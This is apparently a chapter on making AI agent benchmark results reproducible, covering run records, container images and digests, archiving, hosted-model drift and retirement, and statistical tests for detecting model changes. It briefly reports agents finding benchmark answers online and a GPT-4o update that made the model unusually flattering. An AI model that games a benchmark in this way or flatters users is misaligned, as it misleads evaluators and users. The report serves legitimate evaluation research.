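| Environment | One stored image per task, with its digest | Evaluator | Needed | Needed |
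| Harness | Commit `91c0d5e` | Evaluator | No | Needed |
| Prompts | System prompt and task template in full | Evaluator | No | Needed |
| Provider's added instructions | Not disclosed | Unknown | No | Needed |
| Tools | Shell, file editor and submit command, with descriptions | Evaluator | No | Needed |
| Stopping rules | 100 steps or 60 minutes | Evaluator | No | Needed |
| Model requested | `model-m` | Evaluator | No | Needed |
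| Model reported | `model-m-2026-09-14` | Provider | No | Needed |
| Weights and serving software | Not disclosed | Unknown | No | Needed |
| Endpoint | The provider's own API | Evaluator | No | Needed |
| Date | 3–5 November 2026, with a time for each call | Evaluator | No | Useful |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort, no seed offered | Evaluator | No | Needed |
| Other sampling defaults | Not documented | Unknown | No | Needed |
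| Retries | One restart after a crash; 24 trials restarted | Evaluator | Useful | Needed |
| Cost | 600 million input and 18 million output tokens; $1,380 at list prices | Provider | No | Useful |
| Trial results | Final code, test output, mark and status for each trial | Evaluator | Needed | Useful |
| Transcripts | Every message, tool call and error | Evaluator | Useful | Useful |
| Model's reasoning | Summaries only | Provider | No | Useful |

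To re-score the run, a second team starts the stored image for each task, applies the agent's final code and runs the tests, then combines the marks using the scoring rule. The team needs the stored images because the tests run inside them and could give different results with newer libraries. It does not need the model, the harness or the prompts, so the unknown entries do not prevent re-scoring.

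The team can also check the judgement calls. Suppose nine of the 24 restarted trials crashed again and counted as failures. Leaving them out would raise the score to 63.6% (948 out of 1,491). If the first team had stored only the 1,500 marks, a reader could check the average but not see which failures were crashes or whether the tests had marked the code correctly.

The second team needs nearly everything else in the table to re-run the evaluation, and three of those entries are unknown. Suppose the team follows the record and scores 55%. If the provider now reports a different model name, a changed model is an obvious possible cause. If the name is the same, the team can rule out differences in the harness, prompts, tools and images by checking them against the record. The discrepancy could still come from chance, the provider's added instructions, its undocumented defaults or its serving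 software, and outsiders can investigate the last three only indirectly.

With an open-weight model on its own machines, the first team could have filled in all three unknown entries.

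## Keeping the container findable and runnable

The FixBench record includes a digest for each task's environment image. To use the digest, a second team needs a copy of the image and a computer that can run it under the original conditions.

### Tags, digests and DOIs

Evaluators usually share images through a *registry*, an online service such as Docker Hub that stores images and lets anyone download them. The simplest way to request an image is by tag, as in `fixbench/task-417:v1.2`. The registry sends whichever image the owner last attached to the tag `v1.2`, so the same request may return a different image later.

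A request by digest has the form `fixbench/task-417@sha256:` followed by 64 characters. An image is a stack of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. A short file called a *manifest* lists the digest and size of every layer, and the image's digest is computed from this manifest. Changing one byte in a layer therefore changes that layer's digest, the manifest and the image's digest. Docker checks the digests as it downloads, so a team that requests an image by digest gets either the original image or an error.

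A digest identifies a container image but does not ensure that anyone keeps it, so attempts to retrieve an image by its digest often fail. For *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) collected the addresses and digests of 3,620 images that software projects had uploaded in 2023. About two years later, 2,079 (57%) were no longer accessible. Developers routinely delete images from everyday software builds, so losses should be lower among images meant for archiving.

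An organisation that creates a DOI registers a web address and a description of the object with an agency such as DataCite, and must keep the address up to date if the object moves. If the object has to be removed, DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends that the organisation create a page explaining what used to be there and point the DOI to it. DataCite does not create these pages automatically, so whether a DOI keeps working depends on the organisation that maintains it.

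A DOI also does not guarantee that the deposited files stay the same. Zenodo lets depositors add, remove or change files for a month after publication, according to its help page *Manage files*. Two readers could therefore download different files under the same DOI. If the paper prints a digest beside the DOI, each reader can check whether their files are the ones the paper describes.

Software Heritage is a non-profit archive of public source code. Unlike a registry, it exists to preserve what it collects. Its identifiers are fingerprints of the contents, like digests, and can refer to a single file, a folder or a commit. It would suit FixBench's harness and grader, whose commits otherwise remain available only as long as the website hosting them keeps them. Malka and colleagues archived the code for their study there. Built images need to be archived elsewhere, because Software Heritage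 collects source code.

| | Image digest | Software Heritage identifier | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One exact image | One exact file, folder or commit of source code | A record with a landing page |
| Can the contents change? | No | No | Yes, if the repository allows it |
| Who undertakes to keep the contents? | Nobody | Software Heritage, once it has archived the code | The repository, under its own rules |
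| What remains if the contents disappear? | A way to check any surviving copy | A way to check any surviving copy | A description or tombstone page, if the organisation maintains one |

A run record can use Software Heritage identifiers for the code, digests for the container images and a DOI for the record as a whole.

### Storing the image or the instructions for building it

An image can take up gigabytes, whereas the *Dockerfile*, the list of instructions for building it, is often a few lines long. Archiving only the Dockerfile therefore saves space. Malka and colleagues reviewed 60 works that discuss Docker and reproducibility, and some of these works treat sharing the Dockerfile as equivalent to sharing the image.

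A Dockerfile is not equivalent to the image built from it, because many of its instructions depend on the day they run. The line `pip install flask` installs whatever version of the Flask library is current. Even the first line, which names an existing image to build on, usually does so by tag, and a tag can later be moved to a different image.

To measure the effect, Malka and colleagues took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. For 1,096 images, they could also compare the packages in the rebuilt image with those in the original.

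| Test | Images that passed |
|---|---|
| The Dockerfile still builds | 3,836 of 5,298 (72%) |
| Same packages, in any version | 573 of 1,096 (52%) |
| Same major version of every package | 406 of 1,096 (37%) |
| Same major and minor version of every package | 271 of 1,096 (25%) |
| Exactly the same version of every package | 70 of 1,096 (6%) |
| Same image digest | None |

If FixBench's 500 Dockerfiles failed to build at the same rate, about 140 tasks would have no environment after two years. Most of the other tasks would have an environment with at least some different software.

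The problem in the last row of the table is less serious than it looks, because two images can have different digests and behave identically. For *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built Dockerfiles from 1,123 GitHub projects twice each on the same platform. Only 30 gave the same digest both times. Standardising the timestamps made the digests match for another 209, but the remaining 884 still differed, often because of system logs or leftover caches. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers differed from the published ones, one by nine bytes in size and the other by two. Such small differences seem unlikely to change a benchmark score.

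Rebuilding a container image can bring in a new version of a testing library, which could easily change a benchmark score. A team that has only the rebuilt image cannot tell whether the differences are harmless, because it has no original for comparison.

More careful Dockerfiles help somewhat. In Solarin's small example, two builds produced the same digest after the base image was specified by digest, a library's version was fixed and the timestamp was standardised. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 106 of 121 official Docker images from 2023 (88%), which experts maintain. But when they tested the standard advice on ordinary Dockerfiles, whether a Dockerfile followed it explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image would build, and 12% of the variation in how many packages changed version. A Dockerfile can specify every version exactly and still fail to build if one of those versions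 is no longer available online.

Package managers such as Nix and Guix aim to make software rebuild exactly, and can produce images that Docker runs. Malka and colleagues recommend considering them if rebuilding matters. Most benchmarks already use ordinary Dockerfiles, so storing the finished image is the practical choice for them. The Dockerfile should go with it because an image is hard to inspect or modify, and a reader may want to know how the evaluator made it or replace one library.

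### Docker Hub and Zenodo

MORF put its images on Docker Hub and its configuration files on Zenodo, and the two services make very different commitments.

Docker lets every account have unlimited public repositories on Docker Hub. Its page on usage and limits gives no expiry date for images, but also no guarantee that Docker will keep them, and Docker reserves the right to restrict or charge accounts that store too much. In 2020, Docker announced that it would keep free accounts' inactive images for only six months, then postponed the policy. It later planned to charge for storage, but Docker (2025) delayed those charges indefinitely and promised six months' notice before introducing them. That notice would help only if someone was still monitoring the account, which is doubtful five years after a paper comes out.

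Download limits are a smaller problem. People without an account can make 100 downloads every six hours from one IP address, and people with a free account can make 200. If each of FixBench's 500 images counts as one download, downloading them all would take at least 24 hours without an account or 12 hours with a free one. Paid accounts have no such limit.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs Zenodo as part of its mission to make research results available. According to *Infrastructure*, Zenodo's description of its set-up, CERN has an experimental programme planned for at least 20 more years. Zenodo keeps two replicas of each file on different servers and a daily backup about 3.5 km away, and it uses checksums to detect corrupted files. Its commitment to preserving files is much stronger than Docker Hub's, though it still depends on one institution.

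Zenodo also makes it difficult to withdraw old records. Owners can delete a record themselves in the first 30 days (Zenodo FAQ, *Can I delete my record after publishing?*, 2026). After that, they have to submit a request with a reason (OpenAIRE, *Zenodo introduces a new way to manage and correct published records*).

The main obstacle is size. By default, a Zenodo record can hold up to 50 GB and up to 100 files. According to *Manage storage quota*, each user gets another 150 GB to spread across their records. Whether a benchmark fits depends largely on how much data its images share. Suppose FixBench's 500 images share 1.5 GB of layers and each adds 80 MB of its own. Saved as separate files, they would take up 790 GB, but storing the shared layers once would reduce the total to 41.5 GB. The team could then pack all the layers into one archive file and deposit it in a single record.

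Using both services makes sense, with Docker Hub for convenient downloads and Zenodo for the lasting copy. The team should check that the Zenodo copy preserves the original image manifests, because some export tools write new ones, and the images would then no longer match the digests in the run record.

### What the container leaves out

Even an intact image contains only part of the environment. A container also uses the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Images also usually work on only one type of processor. An image built for Intel-type chips may fail on a machine with an ARM chip, or run slowly through software that imitates an Intel-type chip.

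Speed can affect scores whenever a trial has a time limit. In a task that asks an agent to train a machine learning model, a faster GPU allows more training before time runs out. The speed of the servers running the agent's own model also affects how much it can do. FixBench allows 100 steps or 60 minutes. If each step takes 20 seconds, the agent can use all 100 steps in about 33 minutes. If the provider is busy and each step takes 40 seconds, the agent runs out of time after 90 steps. The record should therefore include the time limit, the processor and GPU types, and the time taken by each step.

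Memory limits can matter even more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on the command line. According to gu-log's summary, *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting capped each container at its guaranteed amount, which left no room for even a brief spike in use. Four other settings allowed between 1.5 and 5 times that amount, and the last had no limit.

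The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Anthropic points out that the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

Crashes were part of the problem. The infrastructure error rate was 5.8% at the strictest setting and fell as the limits loosened. A crash caused by a brief spike in memory use reveals little about the model. But extra memory can also make a task easier, for instance by letting an agent install a large package or run a whole test suite at once. No single setting is correct, so evaluators have to record the one they used, including both the guaranteed amount and the maximum. Two teams that each report "4 GB" could be enforcing it very differently.

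Most evaluators probably use something between Anthropic's two extremes, so the usual effect should be smaller than 6 points. Epoch AI thinks the environment typically has little impact compared with the harness, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to choose its limits. Its developers ran the tasks with ample spare capacity, then looked for reasonable limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of those that remain are refusals or answers that exceed the maximum length. A future agent that works differently, for example by running many processes at once, could still hit limits that did not affect the agents used for calibration.

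Sometimes the environment does not run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its score would be 70.0%. On all 500 tasks, its score could be as low as 66.8% if it failed the missing 23, or as high as 71.4% if it solved them all. A difference that large could change the order of models with close scores.

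A container also does not preserve anything the agent reaches over a network. An agent that installs a library during a trial gets the version available that day, even if the evaluator fixed every version in the image. The evaluator can prevent this by blocking the connection or providing a stored copy of the package index, but either measure changes what the agent can do, so the evaluator has to note it in the record.

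Live websites are harder to deal with because pages change and disappear, and search engines change their rankings. Epoch AI notes that evaluators also have to keep adding to their lists of blocked sites, because agents sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. If a second team reruns the benchmark with the original list, its agent may find answers that were not online the first time, but updating the list changes the configuration.

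One solution is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, released in 2025, does this for questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Every agent searches the same collection of about 100,000 documents, which evaluators can store and identify by digest. The search tool is also part of the configuration, since a better one finds more of the relevant documents. Searching a prepared collection is less realistic than searching the whole web, with its spam, paywalls and contradictory pages.

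Evaluators who need the live web can save every page the agent opens. Zenodo can now display the standard file format for archived websites (Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge, 2026, *Zenodo performance*, and earlier posts on the same blog). Saved pages let a reader check whether the agent found a leaked answer. They are much less useful for re-running the benchmark, because in a new trial the agent will probably search for different things and open pages that nobody saved.

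### One identifier for each run

A run record may contain thousands of files, and the team publishing it has to decide which need a DOI. Suppose the FixBench team runs the benchmark five more times, attempting each of the 500 tasks once per run. Each of the 2,500 trials would have a transcript, the agent's final code and a test log, for a total of 7,500 files.

Giving each trial its own DOI would let anyone cite a trial directly, but the team would then have 2,500 landing pages and descriptions to maintain. Someone who wanted to re-score the runs would have to collect the files from 2,500 records, and would need a complete list of trials to know whether any were missing. Creating so many records would also add to the load on Zenodo. Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge report that heavy automated traffic has already slowed the service down and sometimes makes uploads fail.

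Since the team needs a list in any case, it can put the DOI on the list. Image manifests provide a model, because a single digest protects every file they cover. A manifest for a run could begin like this, with the digests shortened:

```
run            FixBench 1.2, Model M, run 3 of 5
configuration  sha256:7be1...
images         sha256:c40d...  (list of 500 image digests)

trial 417      image sha256:91ac...  finished, failed
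  transcript   sha256:0d5e...  212 KB
  final code   sha256:a6f3...    4 KB
  test log     sha256:e812...   31 KB
```

The other 499 trials follow in the same form. For each run, the team deposits the manifest, the configuration and the trial files in one Zenodo record. The 1,500 trial files would exceed the limit of 100 files per record, so the team packs them into one archive. It leaves the manifest outside the archive so readers can look at it before downloading anything large. At about 200 bytes per line, the manifest would be roughly 400 KB.

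The images and the harness are the same in all five runs, so they go in a separate record that every manifest refers to. The whole evaluation then needs six DOIs instead of 2,500.

| | One DOI per trial | One DOI per run |
|---|---|---|
| DOIs for five runs | 2,500, plus one for the shared images | 5, plus one for the shared images |
| Citing one trial | By its DOI | By the run's DOI and the trial number |
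| Checking one file | Needs a digest in that trial's record | Compare it with the digest in the manifest |
| Noticing a missing trial | Needs a separate list | Compare the manifest with the benchmark's task list |

The paper should print the digest of each manifest next to its DOI. A reader can then check the manifest against that digest, and any transcript against the manifest. If someone has altered even one character of a transcript since publication, its digest will not match the one in the manifest. Matching digests do not prove that the files were accurate in the first place, or that the team did not leave out a sixth run.

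One DOI for all five runs would be simpler still, and would be enough for a paper that reports only their average. With separate DOIs, though, another researcher can cite a single run, and the team can later add a sixth without changing the records of the first five. A single trial has no benchmark score of its own, so the run is the smallest unit that a published score can refer to.

A manifest also makes corrections easier to follow. If the team discovers that a faulty test gave 12 trials the wrong mark, it can publish a new version of the record and leave the old one in place. The unchanged transcripts and final code keep their digests. A reader can compare the two manifests to see which 12 marks the team corrected and confirm that the agent's work is the same.

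## Model changes, retirements and hidden instructions behind an API

The FixBench record has a digest for every image and trial file, but only a name for the model, `model-m-2026-09-14`. Outsiders cannot compute a digest of a hosted model because they don't have its files. The team's container holds the programs that send each question and mark the answer, but the provider runs the model and decides what its name refers to.

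Rerunning the FixBench container years later would send the same questions to whatever model the provider then served under the old name, or return an error. The provider might have moved the name to a new model, changed how it runs the old one, withdrawn it, or altered instructions and settings that evaluators never see. Some of these changes appear in a changelog, but evaluators have to infer others from the model's outputs.

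### Names that move to a new model

Besides dated snapshots, many providers offer *aliases*, general names that they can point at newer versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documentation of five developers and one hosting company in October 2026. Four of the six offered aliases, and Mistral warned that alias users might get changes without notice.

A model name that includes a version number can also start pointing to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 8 October, eight weeks after the first release, Google announced that it was automatically routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

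Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 90.8% for the new model and 81.6% for 3.7 Flash. Anyone who re-ran an evaluation of 3.7 Flash in November under the original name could therefore get a score about nine points too high, with no error message. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the two models score 45.4% and 45.7%, so a re-run would not reveal the switch.

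Google has also published different scores for the old model. Its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* gave 85.1% on the same version of Terminal-Bench. A different harness, different settings or chance could explain the 3.5-point gap.

Facchini writes that Google disclosed the rerouting only in its changelog, not in the model's responses. But the study's October run requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by name, so it did not test which model name the API reports when someone requests the old model. The reported name in a run record may therefore still reveal such a switch.

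Consumer apps can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually flattering in ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the app called the model GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

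### Snapshots served in a new way

A snapshot fixes at most the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider can still change the software and processors that run the model, the filters around it and its default settings. According to Facchini, only Anthropic promises without restrictions that its snapshots will stay the same, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and defaults. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter an unchanged model's output.

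Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. If a new filter blocks more requests, a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark could fall even though its skills are the same.

Hosting companies also change their hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that, in December 2025, flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

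Facchini's main experiment tested whether a snapshot's behaviour stays the same over a year. In September 2025, the GPT-4.1 snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` read the same startup pitch 5,400 times and decided how much to invest. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. On average, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious universities. A year later, with identical prompts, the gap was €12,966, and a preference for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared.

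The study measured nine such effects. If nothing had changed, differences this large across all nine would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. But none was individually significant in the stricter test, which accounted for the small number of founder names and for testing nine effects at once. A third run, five weeks after the second, gave similar results to the second, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation.

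The snapshot's behaviour therefore probably changed, though the evidence for any particular effect is weaker. The cause is unknown. Facchini did not store the model name that the API reported in 2025, and outputs alone cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it served the snapshot or replaced the model behind it.

Changes can also happen much faster. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, with identical sampling settings. In the later run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took 18 minutes, so serving conditions may have changed partway through.

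A change during data collection is particularly harmful if an evaluator finishes testing one model or prompt before starting another, because the change then looks like a difference between them. TRACE, the framework Hagar built for the election experiment, can run trials in random order, which spreads the effect of any change across all conditions.

### Snapshots that disappear

Providers eventually retire their snapshots. The table gives their stated notice periods and some recent cases. The first row comes from OpenAI's deprecation page, and the others from Facchini's review of company documentation.

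| Company | Stated notice for models | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months if generally available, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 and o3: 6 months, ending 11 December 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Google | None for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months, ended 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral | 6 months if generally available, otherwise 1 month | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months, ended 31 May 2026 |
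| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 |
| Together AI (a host) | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: left its shared service on 14 May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their policies state. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1. None of the companies' contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in documentation that the company can edit.

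Even full notice does not help a reader who finds a paper after the model has been retired. The GPT-5 snapshot dates from August 2025, so it will have been available for 16 months when it is retired. After 11 December, outsiders will no longer be able to run o3 through the standard API on the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI left out.

A company can retire a model from its app and its API at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). An older version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed `chatgpt-4o-latest` for removal from the API on 17 February. Two dated GPT-4o snapshots remain in the API until January 2027, so a study that used one of them can be repeated for 11 months longer than one that used the app.

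OpenAI's API now has an optional `shutdown_date` field for each model. A harness could copy it into the run record automatically, so readers know how long they have to attempt a re-run.

### Instructions and settings that evaluators cannot see

In a consumer app, the provider writes the system prompt, selects the tools and decides what the app remembers about each user, so two people who type the same question may send the model quite different text. The provider also controls how long the model thinks. OpenAI's *Model release notes* say that the company tunes the thinking time of each ChatGPT model separately and will keep adjusting it. Hagar used an open harness for the election experiment because commercial products rarely let researchers see or control the whole memory system.

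System prompts can also change suddenly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Grok on the social network X received a modified system prompt three times in 2025. The company blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Because all three involved the version on X, they do not show that researchers who used Grok through the API with their own system prompt got the same instructions.

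Evaluators have much more control through an API than through an app, since they normally write the system prompt and choose the tools and settings. The provider may still add instructions, filter requests or route them to different machines. Most documented cases of altered prompts involve apps, so it is unclear how common hidden additions are in APIs.

Hidden or fixed settings are easier to document. In Facchini's study, Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature setting, and Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash did not allow thinking to be switched off. Google's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash lists a default thinking level of medium for one model and high for another. An evaluator who changes models without specifying this level may also change the amount of thinking. Setting every available option explicitly is safer.

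The choice of API can also affect scores. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own API and the widely used OpenAI-compatible format. The model was nominally the same, so a record that names only the model and provider would omit the likely reason for the difference.

### Detecting a change from outside

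Responses from OpenAI's older Chat Completions API include a `system_fingerprint`, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the response. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested this field between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt 69,600 times to six OpenAI model names, from one account and with the same seed and settings. The GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 8.4% of responses. Two responses picked at random would therefore share a code at most 8.4% of the time. Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 codes.

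An evaluator who compared one response from each of two runs would thus nearly always find different codes. OpenAI does not say publicly what the code covers, so many of these differences may have little effect on outputs. Across thousands of responses, the alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with two other GPT-4o snapshots, which showed that the alias pointed to the August snapshot. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API omits it.

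#### Repeating fixed prompts

The other approach is to compare the model's outputs over time. Stability Monitor, the system that flagged Parasail's hardware change, works as follows:

1. It sends a fixed set of prompts, with several requests for each, until it has 800 short answers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together these lists form a *fingerprint*, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's field.
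2. It takes another fingerprint every few hours. For each prompt, it measures how far apart the old and new answers are, using a statistic called energy distance. This is twice the average distance between an old and a new answer, minus the average distance between two old answers, minus the average distance between two new ones. If those averages are 5, 3 and 3, the energy distance is 4. If all three are 3, it is 0.
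3. It adds up the distances for all the prompts, then mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random and calculates the total again. After many such shuffles, it counts how often a random split gives a total at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, the model has probably changed.
4. It combines the evidence from successive fingerprints and declares a change when the evidence passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

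The last step is necessary because repeated tests produce false alarms. Fingerprinting an unchanged model every four hours, with a 5% false-alarm rate per comparison, would produce about 110 false alarms a year.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on five types of change to a model they hosted themselves. It immediately detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but there were too few tests to estimate an error rate.

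In November 2025, Stability Monitor found large differences between hosts of one open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. Nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the version hosted by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. A host may trigger change events this often because it spreads requests across different machines, not necessarily because it keeps replacing the model.

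Because the answers are only a few tokens long, the system could miss a change that affects only long coding tasks. It could also miss a change that the provider reverses before the next fingerprint.

#### Using the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, called *logprobs*. Logprobs contain much more information than the chosen token alone, so a test that uses them needs far fewer requests.

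Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token and store the logprobs. They repeat this several times and average the logprobs for each possible token. At a later date they do the same and calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To test whether that difference is unusually large, they compare it with the differences they get after randomly shuffling the responses between the two dates.

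To measure how well their test works, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by further training, adding noise or removing weights. They compared their test with one that checks for changes in accuracy on 100 algebra questions, and with Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of longer answers.

| Test | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it detected well | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
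|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The AUC here is the probability that the test gives a larger difference for an altered model than for an unchanged one compared with itself. Unlike a detection rate, it does not depend on how many false alarms the user accepts. The tests used only ten answers per prompt, and the two text-based tests would probably improve with more.

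Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models served by hosting companies. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. This is consistent with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, since that change could have happened later or been too small to detect. The monitoring used a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and no provider confirmed any particular change. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details.

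The test needs logprobs, and Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The test also misses changes that appear only after the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. It may flag changes too small to affect a benchmark score, so evaluators have to run a larger test when it detects a change.

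For APIs without logprobs, a related method called B3IT looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. A small change to the model can then alter which token is more likely. According to Leshin and colleagues, the drawback is that evaluators must find suitable prompts for each endpoint and may have to search again after a change.

#### Comparing two endpoints

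Model Equality Testing can also show whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers at one point in time. This is useful if the original host has withdrawn a model and a second team wants to re-run a benchmark through another host.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an endpoint with an authentic copy of the model running on the evaluator's own machines. They rank each answer from the API among answers from the local copy. If the models are the same, the API's answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so clustering at one end means the models differ. Zhu and colleagues report that the test detects quantization, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution better than earlier methods for the same number of requests. But the test needs the original weights, so outsiders cannot use it on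 a closed model.

Any test based on outputs is vulnerable to a provider that wants to hide a change. If the provider recognises the test prompts, it can keep giving the old answers to them while changing its answers to everything else. Zhu and colleagues designed their requests to be hard to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the test, while keeping the rest private and changing them over time. If only the private prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

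### The drift-audit artifact

These tests work best if evaluators collect a baseline when they run the benchmark. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, require one. The rule would apply to papers whose main claims rely on a hosted model. Their authors would submit a small *drift-audit artifact* with three parts:

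- **Probes:** a short set of prompts that check for behaviour that should stay the same, such as producing a required format, calling a tool correctly or refusing a particular request.
- **Provenance metadata:** a machine-readable description of where the results came from.
- **A rerun script:** a program that repeats the probes later, at limited cost, and describes any changes.

For FixBench, the probes could ask Model M to edit a named file with the file editor or to return its answer in the required format. The run record already contains most of the metadata. If a second team got 55% instead of 63.2%, it could run the probe script before spending $1,380 on another attempt. A failed tool call would suggest that the model or API had changed.

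Passing every probe would be weaker evidence. A model can call tools correctly and still be worse at repairing code. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If Model M now fails a probe 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 attempts will all succeed. Adding a Stability Monitor fingerprint or stored logprobs would make the artifact more sensitive.

The position paper also calls on providers to number each change in behaviour and publish machine-readable changelogs. It predicts that this would make replications more stable and make it quicker to find out why results stop reproducing. Conferences could test this by comparing papers with and without the artifact. But the artifact can only help explain a failed re-run, since the script will still return an error once the provider has retired the snapshot.

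### Graders behind an API

A benchmark may depend on a second hosted model to mark the answers, and that model can change too. Researchers faced this problem before they used chatbots as graders. Many used the Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is, and its operators retrained it from time to time.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, resubmitted old texts to the service, including RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts that researchers use to test whether models produce toxic text. The service had rated 21,744 of these prompts as toxic when the set came out in 2020, but it rated only 11,676 as toxic in February 2023.

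The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had stored the outputs of 37 models and their toxicity scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic. Only 13 models' scores had changed, and the others that moved did so because models around them rose or fell.

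Some researchers had unknowingly mixed versions of the scoring service. They reused the published scores for the prompts but scored their models' new outputs with the current version. This made the models look less toxic than they did when one version scored everything.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts whenever someone compares models. This makes the comparison fair, and it is possible only because the models' outputs were saved. It does not reproduce the original scores, because the service did not offer its older versions.

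Dated snapshots have made it easier to reuse the same language-model grader, but only until the provider retires them. The CARE-MH researchers could check published mental-health results with the original GPT-4o grader. OpenAI plans to shut down two GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027, which will end such checks for studies that used those versions as graders. Providers can also retire hosted grading tools. OpenAI has made its Evals dashboard, API and graders read-only, plans to shut them down on 30 November 2026 and has advised users to move to other software.

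A model plays the customer in tau-bench, so changing that model changes what the agent has to respond to and can affect the score. The record needs the same fields for every hosted model in the benchmark, including each model's prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* found that editing a grader's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions.

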